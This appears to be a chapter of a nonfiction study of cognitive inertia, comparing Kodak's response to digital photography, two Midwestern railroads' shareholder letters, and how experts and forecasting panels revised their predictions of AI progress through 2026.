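### Kodak's attempts at renewal

Kodak had used the razor-and-blade model since the days of its founder, George Eastman, and people often cite it as a company that ignored digital photography until too late. Natalya Vinokurova and Rahul Kapoor checked this against annual reports from 1958 to 2006, regulatory filings, speeches and internal documents, and interviewed 27 people who had spent an average of 24 years at the company. They found little evidence of inertia and a great deal of activity:

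- In 1975, the Kodak engineer Steve Sasson completed the first portable digital camera. Managers did not bring it to market, because of its cost, its low resolution and doubts that customers wanted to see photographs on a television.
- By 1978, Kodak's forecasts anticipated that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s.
- From the early 1980s, about a third of the research budget went to digital technology, and from 1984 separate business units worked on selling it.
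- In 1988, Kodak bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion to reduce its dependence on photography.
- In 1991, it introduced a digital camera for professionals at $20,000 or more, and sold 974 of them by 1994.
- In 1993, the board dismissed the chief executive and hired George Fisher from Motorola. Fisher expected digital products to break even in 1997, but they lost $440 million that year.
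- In the mid-1990s, Fisher tried to sell the whole company, and talked to Xerox, Intel and Procter & Gamble, among others.

In 2004 and 2005, Kodak had the largest share of American digital camera sales. In 2007, it began selling inkjet printers and reversed its old pricing model, charging about $50 more than competitors for the printer and half as much for the ink. Kodak went bankrupt in 2012.

Kodak's history also counts against a simple explanation based on company identity. The way it described its business in regulatory filings barely changed between 1971 and 1993, then changed repeatedly as successive chief executives redefined the company.

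Vinokurova and Kapoor instead blame a combination of high aspirations, uncertainty and what they call an illusion of resilience. Kodak's leaders compared every new business with film, which was so profitable that the alternatives looked poor. They could not tell when customers would switch or which digital business would make money. Film continued to grow through most of the 1990s, so the old technology looked healthier than it was. As a result, Kodak kept abandoning one strategy for another, and its employees lost a clear sense of direction. In *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025), the published version of the study, Vinokurova and Kapoor question whether such renewal efforts can work when expectations are this high and the future this uncertain.

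This convincingly rebuts the claim that Kodak did not see digital photography coming or did nothing about it, but it is less convincing as a rebuttal of cognitive inertia. Expecting a new business to match the profits of film could be part of an outdated mental model, and a company can launch dozens of products while judging them all by the old standard. Vinokurova and Kapoor accept that Kodak's half-hearted effort in photocopiers in the 1970s fits the usual account, because Kodak was used to selling through dealers, while copier companies rented out machines and charged by the copy. They reasonably doubt that the photocopier effort contributed to a bankruptcy more than thirty years later.

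The comparison makes it harder to argue that a different decision in 1993 would have saved Polaroid. Kodak had far more money and sold digital cameras, but still failed. Fujifilm, which spent a similar share of its sales on research, survived. A study of how Fujifilm's managers thought about film during the 1990s might reveal more about the effect of mental models than another account of Polaroid or Kodak.

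### Two railroads and fifty letters

*Cognitive Change, Strategic Action, and Organizational Renewal* (Barr, Stimpert and Huff, 1992) compared two railroads in the American Midwest, the Chicago and North Western and the Rock Island, which were similar in size, territory and freight. Between 1949 and 1973, railroads' share of traffic among the major carriers fell from 58 to 38 per cent as trucks and other competitors took business. The North Western recovered, but the Rock Island went bankrupt in the mid-1970s.

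To avoid relying on memory, the researchers used the annual letters to shareholders, 25 from each company. They turned each letter into a cause map, a diagram of the causes and effects the writer describes. In one example, freak weather increases the delay in opening the Great Lakes to ships, and the delay reduces shipments of iron ore. Two coders identified the causal statements and agreed about 93 per cent of the time. A change in the map could be a new concept that stayed in later letters, or a link that switched between positive and negative.

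The early maps were similar. In 1951, weather, government and the economy made up 60 per cent of the concepts in the Rock Island's map and 50 per cent in the North Western's. In 1956, the North Western's letter switched to productivity, management and costs, which made up about 70 per cent of its concepts. Its early letters had treated higher freight rates as good for the company, but the 1958 letter called for lower rates to compete with trucks and barges. The Rock Island's map did not change similarly until 1964. By then the company was short of money, its track was in bad condition, and it now planned to merge with the Union Pacific.

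The failing railroad, the Rock Island, noticed its competitors early, although Barr and colleagues had expected it to be slower to do so. Its 1950 letter contained eight concepts about competition from trucks, airlines, barges and pipelines. Managers blamed seven of them on unfair government regulation, and in later letters they described the loss of traffic as temporary. From 1957 to 1961, the map contained no concepts about competition. Like the estate agents who saw the slump, the Rock Island's managers accepted the news without changing their view of how to respond.

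They had some excuse at first, as their operating income shows. The figures are percentages of gross revenue.

| Year | North Western | Rock Island |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 2.3 | 16.0 |
| 1953 | 4.3 | 19.3 |
| 1956 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| 1960 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 1964 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 1967 | 0.5 | −6.3 |
| 1973 | 5.3 | −5.5 |

When the North Western changed its mental model in 1956, it was barely making money, while the Rock Island was still doing well. A manager at the Rock Island could reasonably have seen no need to copy a much less profitable neighbour. That became harder to defend as the Rock Island's income fell year after year, and by 1960 it had lost two-thirds of its 1956 margin. The North Western's new model did not quickly make it profitable, and it had no operating income in 1960 or 1962. It kept revising the model, and by 1965 it was planning to buy businesses that would do well when railroads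 did badly.

Shareholder letters are an imperfect record of what managers think. Public relations staff may draft them, and a company that wants looser regulation has good reason to blame the government in them. Barr and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, but reply that the letters were at least written at the time and appear at regular intervals. They also treat the map as belonging to the company, so it matters little to them who wrote each letter. Authorship matters more when studying cognitive inertia, because a new map may reflect a new manager. Ben Heineman, a corporate lawyer with little railroad experience, took over the North Western in 1956, the same year that its map changed. The letters may therefore show his mental model replacing his predecessor's, rather than anyone revising their own. However, the Rock Island replaced its chairman three times in those 25 years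 and only one of the replacements brought a major change of strategy, so a new chairman was not enough by itself.

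## Experts and institutions judging the progress of AI

Barr and colleagues used shareholder letters to follow the thinking of managers at two railroads year by year, but the letters contain few predictions precise enough to be proven wrong. Forecasts of AI progress usually give a number and a date. Many of those dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked against what happened.

Critics say that experts' forecasts of AI progress were too low and that the experts were slow to revise them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes both criticisms. It argues that experts badly underestimated progress in 2021 on two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI systems) and, even after those surprises, continued to underestimate AI from 2022 to 2024. Only slow revision would be cognitive inertia, since a forecast can also be far too low because something improbable happened. Showing slow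 revision therefore requires forecasts from the same people at two or more dates.

### Predictable revisions

With repeated forecasts, it is possible to look for slow revision without knowing what the right forecast was. Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will pass a certain exam by 2030, and a new model is due next month. They see a 40 per cent chance that the model will do well, which would raise their forecast to 60 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance that it will do badly, which would lower it to 10 per cent. The average of the forecasts they might hold next month is

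0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

which is what they believe today. If the average came to 0.40, they would already have reason to believe 0.40. A rational forecaster's revisions should therefore average zero over many questions, and an upward revision in March should not help anyone predict the revision in April. People who move only half as far as the evidence warrants fail this test, because the other half tends to follow later in the same direction.

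A run of upward revisions is weak evidence of failure if they all have the same cause. If a panel gives a 20 per cent chance to AI progress speeding up, and it does speed up, the panel's forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low, and the panel will raise them month after month. Even twenty low forecasts would all depend on one event, which the panel had said would happen one time in five. A single probability that climbs from 10 to 90 per cent is not proof of irrationality either. If forecasts are well calibrated, nine in ten of those that reach 90 per cent will come true, but only one in ten of those that start at 10 per cent will, so as many as one in nine of those that start at 10 per cent can reach 90. A convincing case for failure would need a long record of forecasts, preferably on largely unrelated subjects.

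### Forecasts that were too low

The evidence that forecasts were too low is strong. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, who are forecasters selected for a record of high accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what then happened:

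| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions whose answers were known, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

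Some people forecast AI progress better than others who had the same information. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast AI benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus gave the best-calibrated forecasts.

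More recent forecasts were also low. Todd (2026) scored his own predictions and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most other forecasters had expected less than he did.

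The largest miss was on open problems in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In the summer of 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. This forecast was much earlier than the one made less than a year before, but the difference is weak evidence of how fast anyone changed their mind, because the respondents were different and the panel's question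 also counted help.

### The same people, nine months apart

That panel, known as LEAP, can also provide the missing comparison. It is the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 per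 cent rose by more than a point and 11 per cent fell by more than a point.

Whether that is too little depends on how strong the evidence from those nine months was. Suppose an expert considers two futures, a slower one in which AI reaches 7.5 on the scale by 2040 and a faster one in which it reaches 9. If the expert gives the faster future a 25 per cent chance, the expected level is 7.875, close to the experts' first average. Raising that level by 0.20 means raising the chance to about 38 per cent. By Bayes' rule, that is correct if the evidence was a little under twice as likely in the faster future as in the slower one. If it was four times as likely, the expected level should have risen by nearly 0.5. In the urn experiments this ratio can be calculated from the contents of the bins, but nobody knows it for AI. Higher benchmark scores are strong evidence about next year's scores but much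 weaker evidence about whether AI will matter as much as farming did.

Little happened in those months to justify the drop of more than a point among 11 per cent of respondents, so some of the movement in both directions is probably noise. As with the estate agents, repeating the questions after one week would have shown how much. The second round came before the mathematical results of September 2026, so it cannot show how the panel reacted to them.

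Arguments seem to have changed people's minds even less than events have. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2022 tournament had incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion, yet neither experts nor superforecasters substantially changed the other group's views. This could be because they were stubborn, or because they had already heard the arguments and so had no reason to revise their views when they heard them again.

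### Dates that recede

Surveys of AI researchers cover a longer period and come closest to a test of predictable revision. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts from 2016 and 2022 for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. If researchers always say that a task is six years away, their date will predictably move six years later over the next six years, whereas a researcher with a settled view and no new information would keep the same date. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two, in a period when AI was improving quickly. Researchers in 2022 even gave future dates for milestones that AI had already passed. They predicted that AI would win at the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a poker program had beaten a former champion in 2019.

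This looks like a failure to revise, although only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Alexander also counts nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none that arrived later, but none could have been late yet, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest forecast date was 2024. The size of the misses is better evidence. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey, while researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

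Researchers from the 2016 survey who were contacted again in 2019 had moved their date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a date of 2047 from a 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The questions in those two surveys were almost identical, though AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that the 2023 survey drew on authors from six publication venues instead of two. If the change is real, researchers revised their forecasts a great deal within a year of ChatGPT's release.

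However, I would not read too much into any of these dates. In 2016, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. A 77-year gap between nearly identical questions suggests that many researchers had no settled mental model to revise.

### Between two trends

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains a forecast from January 2026 that was too low. Cotra had predicted how far AI's time horizon would grow by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra now works, measures it on software tasks. In January, the best model could complete five-hour tasks about half the time, and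 the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Recent models seemed to be improving faster, but it was unclear whether they really were, so Cotra predicted 24 hours.

A forecast between two trends can be the best one available. Suppose the time horizon doubles either every seven months or every four, and both are equally likely. Starting from five hours, a year of progress gives

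5 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 16 hours, or 5 × 2^(12/4) = 40 hours

The midpoint between the two trends, measured in doublings, is about 25 hours, which will be off by 0.64 of a doubling whichever trend holds. Someone who picks one of the trends will be exactly right half the time and off by 1.29 doublings the other half. If the penalty is the square of the error, it is 0.41 for the midpoint and averages 0.83 for picking a trend. If the fast trend holds, a forecaster who chose the midpoint will be too low on every related question without having reasoned badly.

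A forecaster who hedges between two trends does need to move towards one as evidence comes in. Cotra did so within weeks. In February, a new model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, and AI agents were completing some well-specified projects that would take people weeks. By 5 March, Cotra expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Todd gives the same explanation for his low forecasts: in early 2025 he could not tell whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the two. He also says he mistakenly treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 per cent as smaller than a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, when both are one doubling. He says he had corrected both practices by the end of 2025.

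Cotra and Todd already had a second model in mind, unlike newspaper readers in 1918, so their task resembled the one with two bins of coloured balls. They are probably not typical, since people who publish their own errors probably revise their views faster than most.

LEAP's experts seem to have been slower to update. In April 2026, when the time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly the old trend. Earlier that month, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which would give about six hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also did not expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks until 2030. Even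 on the old trend, AI would do so in 2027, so the experts either expected progress to slow sharply or had not worked out what their own short-term forecast implied.

The panel also had recent evidence that it could underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a score of 33 per cent on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030, and that a model reached it soon after the survey closed. This is the best sign of slow revision in the LEAP results, but it rests on only a few related questions, and some experts may have doubted, as Cotra does, that METR could measure longer tasks reliably.

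### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

Not everyone judging AI seems to have an outdated mental model, because low forecasts should then be nearly universal, and they are not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025 from a survey by the website AI Digest.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
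| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of these forecasters followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. Todd made a forecast later, and for a date a year further ahead, but chose a lower number. The evidence for fast progress was therefore available to people who gave it enough weight.

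Even this group badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8 times. Assuming that growth will continue at its past rate, when it actually speeds up, is an ordinary forecasting error.

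*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's prediction.

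The group behind the scenario regularly publishes revisions. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then forecast that AI would probably outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

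METR's estimate implied an acceleration to which even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance. The group therefore had good reason to be surprised, and it changed its forecast within days, though three moves in the same direction within a year might suggest that each was too small. Others revised after the same report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Since they were all reacting to one report, their agreement adds little evidence that the report is right.

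Some of those who did not revise their views had an argument for keeping them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark projections with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. A projection from benchmarks gives the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. This is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, which gave outsiders less reason to revise. If he is right, a benchmark score does not refute someone who expected AI to change research work slowly. But his argument does not justify a low forecast of the score itself, and it is hard to reconcile with revenue growing faster than almost anyone expected.

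A forecast can also be a poor guide to what the forecaster believes, because someone can bring a date forward by years without changing their view of what AI can do. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group because their median date for AI beating them on a forecasting benchmark was 2028, two years before the experts' date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them thought the benchmark favoured machines and that an early win would mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the matter, but it quotes explanations from them that support the point.

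### Institutions

Many people also accuse governments and other institutions of reacting too slowly to AI. Almost all of the 350 foreign policy experts in one survey agreed that governments were failing to keep pace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* asserts that governance systems assume gradual, predictable progress. Neither source compares an institution's beliefs at different dates.

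An institution's slow response to AI is poor evidence that it was slow to change its beliefs. A regulator might raise its estimate of AI's abilities and still need two years to consult the public, draft a rule and get it through a legislature. To tell slow procedure from slow belief revision, researchers would need the institution's published assessments as well as its decisions. If the assessments kept up with the evidence but the rules did not, the delay came from procedure. If the assessments lagged behind evidence the institution already had, cognitive inertia would be a possible explanation.

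Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence would be a natural place to start, because it assesses the field in successive reports that could be compared. Smith (2026) describes the latest in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. A comparison would have to allow for changes of authors, as with the railroads' letters, and check each report against what its authors could have known. No one appears to have published such a comparison for this study or for a government body, so the charge that institutions are slow to revise their beliefs about AI remains untested.
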